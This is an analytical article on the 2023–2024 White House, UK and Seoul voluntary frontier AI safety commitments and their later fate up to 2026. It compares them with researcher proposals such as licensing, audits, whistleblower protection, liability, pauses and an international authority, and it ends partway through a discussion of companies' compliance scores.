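# AI governance proposals left out of the 2023–2024 voluntary commitments

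## The White House, UK and Seoul texts

In 2023 and 2024, the US, UK and South Korean governments asked leading AI developers to state publicly how they would keep their most powerful models safe. This produced three texts: the White House commitments of July and September 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers were already pressing for stronger measures, such as licences for developers, compulsory audits and legal liability for harm, but the texts omit these or include only weaker versions.

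The White House and Seoul texts consist of voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies that include no penalty for breaking them. A company that breaks one may still be liable under general law (for example, a regulator can treat a false public statement as a deceptive business practice), but the commitment itself gives nobody the power to fine or inspect the company. A note on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, described the July 2023 commitments as "non-binding duties".

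Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and answering medical questions, while a narrow model might only read X-rays. The term is relative, so although OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in mid-2023, a new model of the same ability would be far behind in 2026.

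The White House and Seoul texts define their scope by how capable a model is and set no figure for training compute. Researchers and lawmakers often use training compute as a stand-in for capability, because capability is hard to measure before a model exists. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Training a language model is commonly estimated to take six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

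### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust.

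Two of the commitments come under safety. The companies promised to red-team their models (deliberately try to make them fail or cause harm) for all major public releases, using independent experts as well as their own staff. Testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, what a model can do with tools or control of physical equipment, its capacity to copy itself, and bias and discrimination. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments, through a forum they would set up or join.

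On security, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Anyone with a copy of the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, can run the model, so the companies agreed to limit access to staff who need it and to set up programmes to detect insider threats. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find and report flaws.

The remaining four commitments come under trust. The companies would develop watermarks or other marks of origin so that people could recognise AI-generated sound and images (the commitment did not cover writing). They would publish a report with every significant new model, covering its safety tests, limitations and effects on fairness and bias. They would prioritise research on AI's risks to society and build AI systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

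Outsiders can see whether a company publishes a report with a new model or runs a bounty programme. It is much harder to tell whether a company has worked "toward" sharing information or made a field of research a priority, because the text sets no amount or date for either. Even on red-teaming, the companies kept control of how the tests were designed.

A scope clause narrowed the promises further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models (those that produce text, images or sound) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Three days after the announcement, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded models only as capable as GPT-4 or less capable, and apparently also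 specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth (CNAS, 2023). The promises about particular models therefore covered no product available on the day of the announcement.

The clause is also ambiguous about time. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments covered every generative model that later surpassed GPT-4, including cheap and ordinary ones. If the benchmark moves with the industry, they did not cover a model that was the second-best in the world when it was released.

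The White House announced pledges from eight more companies in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Most of them were not competing to build the strongest general-purpose model, so the July test, if read as a moving threshold, would have required little of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for this second group, instead covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself has produced. The two tests are nearly equivalent for a leading developer, but for a company further behind, the September test covers a new flagship model that the July test could miss. It still excludes any new model weaker than the company's best, however many people use it.

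The September version is softer in other places. Its signatories agreed to give attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification the July version did not include, and they made information sharing subject to privacy law and existing contracts. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

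The Biden administration presented the commitments as provisional. In July the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and added that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. In September it called them "an important bridge to government action". The companies intended the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The text specifies neither who decides when this condition is met nor whether a single state's law would be enough.

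### The UK paper and the Bletchley summit

The British text is a government paper that no company signed. The UK had called a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023, and in September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On 27 October the government published its own paper alongside theirs so that readers could compare the policies with it. The government described the paper as "a potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and stressed that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that the paper was not policy that companies had to carry out.

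The menu lists nine processes. Six follow the July White House list: evaluation and red-teaming, reporting and information sharing, security for model weights, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, marks on AI-generated material, and research on risks. The government suggested two more: monitoring for misuse once a model is in use, and control of training data, so that a developer can remove material likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

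The most important process for what came later was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance how it will respond as its models grow stronger. The developer assesses the risks before it develops a model and again before it releases one. It sets thresholds for the levels of risk it will not accept, and ties them to observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. For each threshold, it specifies the protective measures that must be in place before work continues, and it prepares to pause development or release if they are not. The government also advised companies to set lower "buffer" thresholds, so that they would act before reaching the serious ones, and to tell the authorities when a model crossed a threshold and again before deployment. The scheme included outside verification, such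 as independent audits.

The government thought it unlikely that anyone could define a set of tests that would reliably detect all the relevant risks, and it advised companies to weigh other evidence as well, such as expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour in exploratory testing.

Companies answered under the nine headings in their own words. The UK government's page of answers includes policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The press release of 27 October had listed all of them except Inflection.

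Bletchley introduced a role for governments in testing. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models for dangers to national security and society, both before and after release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do this work, and its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. Each government would act within its own law and "depending on their circumstances", which gave them considerable discretion. In the statement, the companies did not promise to hand over models by a given date or to delay releases until testing was finished.

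### The Seoul commitments

Six months later, capability scaling, which had been one option on a list, became a commitment. On 21 May 2024, at the opening of a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI in July 2023, and IBM and Cohere that September. Almost all the White House signatories were American, but xAI was the only American company among the seven newcomers. The others were Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France.

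The signatories committed to three outcomes: to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models effectively; to be accountable for developing and deploying them safely; and to be appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments. Accountability here is largely internal, because the only paragraph under that outcome covers how a company governs itself, assigns roles and provides resources.

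Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it tests for and responds to severe risks, before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The company has to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, how it chose them, what it will do to keep a model below them, and what happens if a model reaches one. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no protective measure could keep the risks below the thresholds.

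No company had made a promise of that kind in the White House texts, and on paper it is the strongest undertaking in any of the three. In practice, its strength depends on the company, which sets the threshold, picks the protective measures and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. "Trusted actors" contribute to setting the thresholds, including the company's home government, but only "as appropriate". The company's discretion has some limits. It must give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The company may later revise its approach if it publicly explains the change.

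The obligation on outside scrutiny is weaker. Companies must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess risks and check that companies follow their frameworks. A company that involved none of them could comply by saying so. Companies may also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted actors.

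The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed all eight White House promises, which the text lists in a single sentence. Companies such as Naver and Zhipu.ai thus took on a list first drawn up for American firms. The scope is slightly wider than in July 2023, because the Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, which includes models that only equal the leaders. A signatory whose best model trails the leaders may, on a literal reading, have no model covered by the commitments.

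The Seoul text doesn't say when the promises end and has no counterpart to the White House language about binding law. Individuals quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* raised regulation instead. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said the commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped it would lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

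### What remains of the texts in 2026

The 2023 White House commitments are now on an archived website whose banner describes the contents as historical material "frozen in time". They were meant to last until there was regulation covering the same issues, which does not yet exist at federal level. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September 2026 that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Read literally, the commitments are still in effect unless state law counts as such regulation.

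It is less clear whether companies regard them that way. Anthropic deleted the commitments from its website in early 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), which credited the watchdog group The Midas Project with the discovery. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said the company still intended to honour them. By July 2026, Anthropic's page on how it meets its voluntary commitments tied its work on catastrophic risk to the Seoul text and a G7 code of conduct. None of the sections on its practices cited the 2023 White House list.

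A newer pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", covers part of the same ground. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers: controls that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories were also more guarded about law than the Biden White House had been. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes their statement that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these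 steps".

The British paper contained no promises that could expire. The government's website labels the page of company policies as a publication of the Sunak government, which left office in 2024. The testing body continued after that government under a new name, the AI Security Institute, and Anthropic lists it among the organisations that evaluate its models. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted Britain's newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, after a meeting with King Charles III. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories. LaCasse reported the agreement on 4 December 2026 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

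The Seoul commitments have lasted best. The UK government added further organisations to the list in February 2025. The original sixteen signatories had grown to twenty by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which it counted twelve companies with published policies. In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which describes the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for further cooperation. The signatories include Britain but not South Korea or the United States, and only five of the original sixteen companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

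Some of what companies promised in Seoul now has a counterpart in law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI developers (SB 53) and other regulatory requirements.

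## What researchers proposed in 2023 and what the texts left out

While governments and companies were preparing the voluntary texts, researchers were publishing plans for regulating the same models by law. *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review from that November, includes licensing regimes, temporary and permanent pauses on AI development, new national institutions and new international agreements among the proposals then under discussion. Three prominent papers from that year made the case for five measures, and each measure appears in at least two of them:

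- compute thresholds, which apply a rule to any model or developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute;
- licensing, under which a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a model;
- mandatory independent audits, in which an outside body checks a model or a company against a stated standard and reports what it finds;
- whistleblower protection, which bars employers from punishing staff who report dangers or breaches to managers, the authorities or the public;
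- liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, which the law can impose only on careless developers (negligence) or on developers regardless of care (strict liability).

### The case for regulating frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), the most detailed of the three papers, argued that companies could not adequately manage the risks of frontier AI by regulating themselves. It came out in July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some of them worked for companies that signed those commitments. They wrote in a personal capacity, and being listed as an author did not imply that a person's employer agreed with the paper or that the person agreed with every claim in it.

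The argument starts from three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, sometimes only after its release, when users find new ways to prompt it or connect it to other tools. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is widely available. Models also spread quickly. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Thieves could also take a model before its developer released it. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that the rules would have to cover a model during its development, at its release and afterwards, not only where people use it in safety-critical work.

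The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed standards, visibility and compliance as three building blocks of rules for frontier AI. Companies, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would develop safety standards together and revise them often, and the law could later make them compulsory. Visibility means that regulators can find out what developers are doing. Companies might disclose information voluntarily or under a legal duty, regulators might audit them directly or through third parties, and the law might protect employees who take safety-critical information to the authorities.

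The mildest option for compliance is voluntary certification. A stronger one is a supervisory authority that can investigate companies, publicise their breaches, fine them and, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. Requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to train one, would let the government intervene before a breach rather than punish it afterwards.

Anderljung and colleagues saw voluntary promises as an early stage of this plan. They expected companies to try out safety practices, some of which would become standards and eventually law, and thought self-regulation could help build the organisations that formal regulation would need.

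The researchers thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appeared inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that licensing might concentrate power in licensed companies and that officials might abuse their control over development. Regulators might come to depend on the industry for expertise and favour it, and developers might move to countries with looser rules. The researchers disagreed among themselves about how to define a frontier model, and offered a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only as an example.

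By contrast, the researchers thought governments could immediately encourage standards and consider ways to increase visibility. The 2023 texts therefore depart less from this paper by omitting a licence than by omitting any duty to inform regulators or any protection for employees who do so.

The paper also includes an initial set of standards, under which developers should assess a model's dangerous abilities and how well they can control it, let outside experts examine it, follow standard rules for releasing it according to the risk, and keep monitoring it after release. The texts cover these standards much better than the paper's other proposals. The UK paper has a counterpart to each, and the White House and Seoul texts have counterparts to most.

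The proposed rules for releasing models differed greatly from the voluntary commitments. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four levels of risk. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions. If the assessment left notable uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model carefully for a period such as 12 months. If a model had some dangerous uses and some safe ones, the developer would restrict who could use it and for what. If a model had severe risks that nobody could reduce with enough confidence, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Their example of this last level is an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture without help.

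The Seoul signatories accepted a similar rule for the extreme case, but each sets its own thresholds instead of following the standardised protocols that Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

### Two other agendas

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, had published a list of demands three months earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) was a brief for governments with seven recommendations. They should:

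1. require independent audits and certification for certain AI systems;
2. regulate access to large amounts of computing power;
3. set up national AI agencies;
4. make developers liable for harm;
5. prevent and track leaks of models;
6. pay for more technical safety research;
7. develop standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content.

The White House commitments contain something close to FLI's last three recommendations, since the companies promised to protect unreleased weights, prioritise research on AI's risks and mark AI-generated sound and images. Of the first four, only the audits have any counterpart, in the use of outside experts for red-teaming. The first four differ from the last three mainly because they would have given auditors, agencies or courts a say over a company's models, while a company can protect its weights or watermark its images without giving anyone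 else that power.

FLI's proposed agencies would decide which AI systems to oversee, require developers to assess the effects of those systems, and have the authority to act on the findings. FLI also objected to the existing American approach, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because an organisation could follow it and still "accept" a risk it was creating for everyone else. The same objection applies in part to the thresholds companies set for themselves under the Seoul commitments.

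The third paper appeared in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, presented their short text as a consensus paper. Its 24 authors included leading AI researchers from North America, Europe, Israel and China, along with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They wanted requirements that rose with the danger:

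- For frontier AI in general, governments should require developers to register models and report incidents. They should also protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers and have access to advanced models before release so that they can test them.
- For models with hazardous capabilities, they should set safety standards and hold developers legally accountable for harm that the developers could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
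- For exceptionally capable future models, such as ones that could escape human control, they should be ready to license development, halt it in response to worrying capabilities, and demand security strong enough to resist hackers working for states.

Bengio and colleagues also asked each major company to promptly make "if-then" commitments, before any of this became law, specifying the safety measures it would take if it found specific dangerous capabilities in its systems. Seven months later the Seoul signatories promised something very similar. The paper, however, presents these commitments as a way "to bridge the time until regulations are in place", and asks for them to be detailed and scrutinised by outsiders. The Seoul text does not mention those regulations and leaves the scrutiny largely to each company.

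They also called on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a more specific request than anything the companies promised.

The British officials who wrote the UK menu knew this literature. In the document, the UK government cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, several of whose authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It also thanked the Centre and FLI for contributions such as comments on drafts. The government showed the document to the companies before publishing it.

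### What experts wanted companies to do

The best evidence of how widely experts supported these ideas is a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, about ten weeks before the first White House commitments. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The researchers invited 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey covered companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what these companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

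Agreement was very high, with an average rating of 1.39. A majority agreed with every statement except one, that laboratories should notify one another before deploying powerful models. Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that laboratories should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them, and 43 of those agreed strongly. Support for external red-teaming was just as high, so the survey results do not explain why, two months later, companies promised the White House red-teaming with outside experts but no audits.

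Laboratory staff were more favourable overall than the other groups, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. Both gaps were statistically significant. The answers on individual statements, shown in the table, suggest that this higher average may not mean the companies' own experts were readier for strict rules than their critics were.

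| Laboratories should ... | Laboratory staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| let researchers from other laboratories examine powerful models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| register large training runs with a state body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
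| notify a state body before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Laboratory staff supported scrutiny by their peers more than the other groups did, but were less supportive of stopping work or reporting to the state. None of the differences on single statements was statistically significant, and they may be due to chance, since there were only 25 laboratory staff and about a dozen people in each of the other groups. The differences do fit the texts, in which companies accepted more outside testing than government control.

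The survey by Schuett and colleagues cannot be used to rank the five measures, because it asked only what laboratories should do. No statement covered government licensing or liability law, neither of which a laboratory can establish itself. The 98% figure is for audits that laboratories would commission themselves, so it does not measure support for a law requiring them. The statement closest to a compute threshold, on registering training runs "above a certain size" with a state body, received 78% agreement but did not specify the size or the body. Whistleblower protection was not on the list, though one respondent suggested adding it.

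At a workshop the researchers held with 21 of the invited experts, participants raised liability as an obstacle to good practice. A company that looked for dangers and disclosed them might create evidence for lawsuits against itself.

The survey may also overstate how much respondents agreed. The researchers chose whom to invite and thought they had probably favoured people they already knew. They also suspected that the statements' general wording raised agreement, since two people can both support "audits" while imagining very different ones. The survey is good evidence that independent checking was uncontroversial among specialists in the spring of 2023, but weak evidence about any particular scheme for carrying it out.

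### The five measures in the three texts

The next table shows what became of each measure. "Absent" means the text has no version of the measure. "Weakened" means companies promised something less demanding. "Optional" means the British menu includes all or part of the measure, which companies may choose to adopt. The White House column uses the July 2023 wording. The September list adds none of the five measures.

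| Measure | White House, 2023 | UK government, 2023 | UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Absent. The scope is models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with no figure for compute. | Optional. Companies could give the government "compute details" before training, but no amount triggers a rule. | Absent. Companies can base their risk thresholds on "model capabilities, estimates of risk" and other factors. |
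| Licensing | Absent. Companies red-team "all major public releases" and need nobody's permission. | Absent. Companies "inform relevant government authorities" but do not need their approval. | Absent. Companies go ahead "only if they assess" that the remaining risks are below their thresholds. |
| Mandatory independent audits | Weakened. Red-teaming draws on "independent domain experts", but the company designs it. | Optional. "Independent audits" are an example of external verification. | Weakened. Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". |
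| Whistleblower protection | Absent. Companies promise an "insider threat detection program". | Absent. The "legal safe harbour" is for security researchers. | Absent. Companies promise "insider threat safeguards". |
| Liability | Absent. The commitments are "consistent with existing laws" and add no duty to pay for harm. | Absent. The paper is "for information only". | Absent. Accountability means assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". |

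Some of these cells involve a judgement. The British entry on compute could count as absent, because a compute threshold needs a number and the UK paper has none. But the paper suggests that a company tell the government, before training, the maximum compute it plans to use, where that compute is and who supplies it. A government with this information from every leading developer would have most of what it needed to apply a threshold later.

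The same passage comes closest to a licence. The company would describe the planned model and its training data, provide evidence from smaller models that the full training run was not too dangerous, and justify going ahead. This is much like applying for a permit, except that nothing in the paper would oblige the company to wait if officials found its justification poor.

Researchers proposed protecting whistleblowers, but none of the three texts does so. All three instead ask companies to guard against insiders who might steal or leak valuable material. The British paper is the most detailed, and recommends screening staff, training them in security and monitoring them throughout their careers. It also recommends a safe harbour (protection from legal action) for security researchers who report flaws in a product, and open communication about product security inside and outside the company.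 It offers no comparable assurance to an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a failed safety test.

Good security is compatible with whistleblower protection, since a law can allow staff to report concerns to a regulator while still forbidding them to remove model weights from the company. But a company that adopted only the security measures would be better able to detect leaks without giving its staff any more protection than before.

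### An unconditional pause

The best-known proposal of 2023 is also missing from all three texts. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 20,000 people had signed it by mid-April. By September the number had passed 30,000, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023).

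FLI's proposed pause would begin immediately, whatever tests of current models showed. Before it ended, laboratories were to have protocols in place that made their systems safe beyond reasonable doubt.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, called for a conditional pause, in which all frontier developers would stop certain research and development if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had given ARC Evals, a team of outside testers that later became METR, early access to GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2, and the testers concluded that the versions they examined did not have such capabilities. On that evidence, a conditional pause would not have stopped any of those three models, while the pause the letter called for would have halted work on their successors.

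Governments and companies took up only the conditional version, which appears in both the British menu and the Seoul commitments. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the letter's best-known supporters in the spring, also moved toward this version in October, when they and their co-authors asked governments to be ready to pause development "in response to worrying capabilities".

The letter did not slow the industry. At the end of May 2023, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause" and that competition had intensified.

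Later proposals for a halt have relied on governments rather than on companies to restrain themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed that states agree to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could proceed safely, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI.

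In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the idea to the US Congress by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It goes further than the 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to hold back for a few months.

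The bill has not become law. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders has kept to the broader aim. Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026) that he had again called for both a pause and a ban in a Senate speech.

### An international authority

Many researchers in 2023 also wanted an international body to oversee frontier AI, because developers might move to escape strict rules in one country and countries might weaken their rules to get ahead. In July, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues described four possible institutions. One would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. Another would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps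 later monitor whether they complied. The other two would widen access to advanced AI and bring leading researchers together to work on safety. Only the standard-setting body would have been an authority in the ordinary sense.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Summit Recommendations* (2023) asked governments to set up a working group after the Bletchley summit to draft a blueprint for a new global agency. The agency would coordinate the governance of advanced AI, advise on safety standards and "ensure global adherence". Anderljung and colleagues expected a slower process, in which countries such as the United States and Britain would regulate first and build an international regime with their allies over time, perhaps through a standards organisation or trade agreements.

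None of the three texts provides for a new authority. The White House said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct, but this was the administration's plan rather than a promise by the companies. At Bletchley, governments agreed to work on safety testing within their own laws. The Seoul text leaves outside decisions mainly to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. Under it, a company's risk thresholds should also be consistent with any relevant international agreements that this government has joined, but companies have little to follow until governments make such agreements.

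On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

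The compact would bring governments closer to the proposals of 2023 in one respect, because states would agree on disclosure and independent checks in addition to the promises companies make. It would still be a much smaller step than creating the agency FLI wanted, since governments could agree on all four subjects without setting up a body to enforce them. The plan may also affect when Britain legislates. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

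## Three explanations for the omissions

There are three main explanations for the gaps in the White House, UK and Seoul texts. The first is that the missing measures need state power, so they never belonged in a list of company promises. The second is that the companies would have refused to sign anything stronger. The third is that the measures were too undeveloped, or too likely to backfire, for anyone to adopt in 2023.

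Which explanation is right affects how we should judge the commitments. If the measures required state authority, governments lost little by leaving them for legislation. If the companies would have refused, governments gave up stronger terms in exchange for signatures. If the ideas were not ready, it was sensible to wait. More than one explanation can apply to the same measure, since companies may dislike a rule that is also badly defined, and the explanation for omitting licensing may differ from the one for omitting whistleblower protection.

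Officials and critics mostly argued about whether the commitments were enough. They said much less about why particular measures were left out, so a good deal of the evidence is indirect.

### The measures need the state

A company cannot license itself or create a general right for injured strangers to sue, although it can promise compensation to particular people. A promise also binds only those who make it. If seven developers accept an expensive restriction and an eighth does not, the eighth can release its models sooner and at lower cost, and the public still faces any dangers those models pose.

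Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, came close to this argument in an Associated Press interview, which Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks...* (2023). Asked which of the July 2023 commitments had been harder to get, she did not name any. She said that the realities of the market were "a constraint on how far these individual companies can go", and that the executive branch and Congress had responsibilities of their own.

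Other officials said that the promises would need laws behind them. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the government needed legislation to hire experts, gain "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable" and make the companies' actions last. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, thought the companies also recognised that the government would have to do much more. NPR reported the same day, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the White House had no exact outline for holding companies to account if they broke their promises.

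Voluntary commitments could be made faster than regulations. *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (Bloomberg Law, June 2023) reported that officials were working with the companies voluntarily partly because they feared regulation would move too slowly to keep up with the technology. On this account, the commitments covered what companies could start doing at once, and proposals that needed a statute had to wait.

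A regulator may also need enforcement powers to demand information, inspect a company's premises and require an audit, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in their case for regulating frontier models. A company can admit inspectors without any law, but it can also withdraw their access if they find something that reflects badly on it.

This explains the absence of licensing well, but it does much less to explain the other gaps, because a company can do several of the missing things without an act of Congress. It can hire an outside auditor and promise to publish the findings, forbid managers to punish staff who raise safety concerns, and announce an amount of training compute above which it will take extra precautions. Nearly all the experts in the 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI thought laboratories should commission audits of their models.

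Companies have moved toward voluntary external audits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 suggested that at higher levels of risk outsiders might need to verify the company's testing "by external audits", as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). The pledge that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 includes an external auditor or evaluator. Only a state can make an audit mandatory, which explains why nobody could promise a mandatory one in 2023 but not why nobody promised a voluntary one.

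People who hold the first view can reply that such promises would have been worth little, because nobody would have checked whether companies kept them. The best evidence for this comes from the White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on what they could show they had done.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they awarded one point if the company's own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. They counted only documents they had found by the end of 2024, and did not use leaks, press reports or other people's analysis.

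The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four signatories had launched five days after the first White House announcement. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned every point, so companies could usually show publicly that they met the text.

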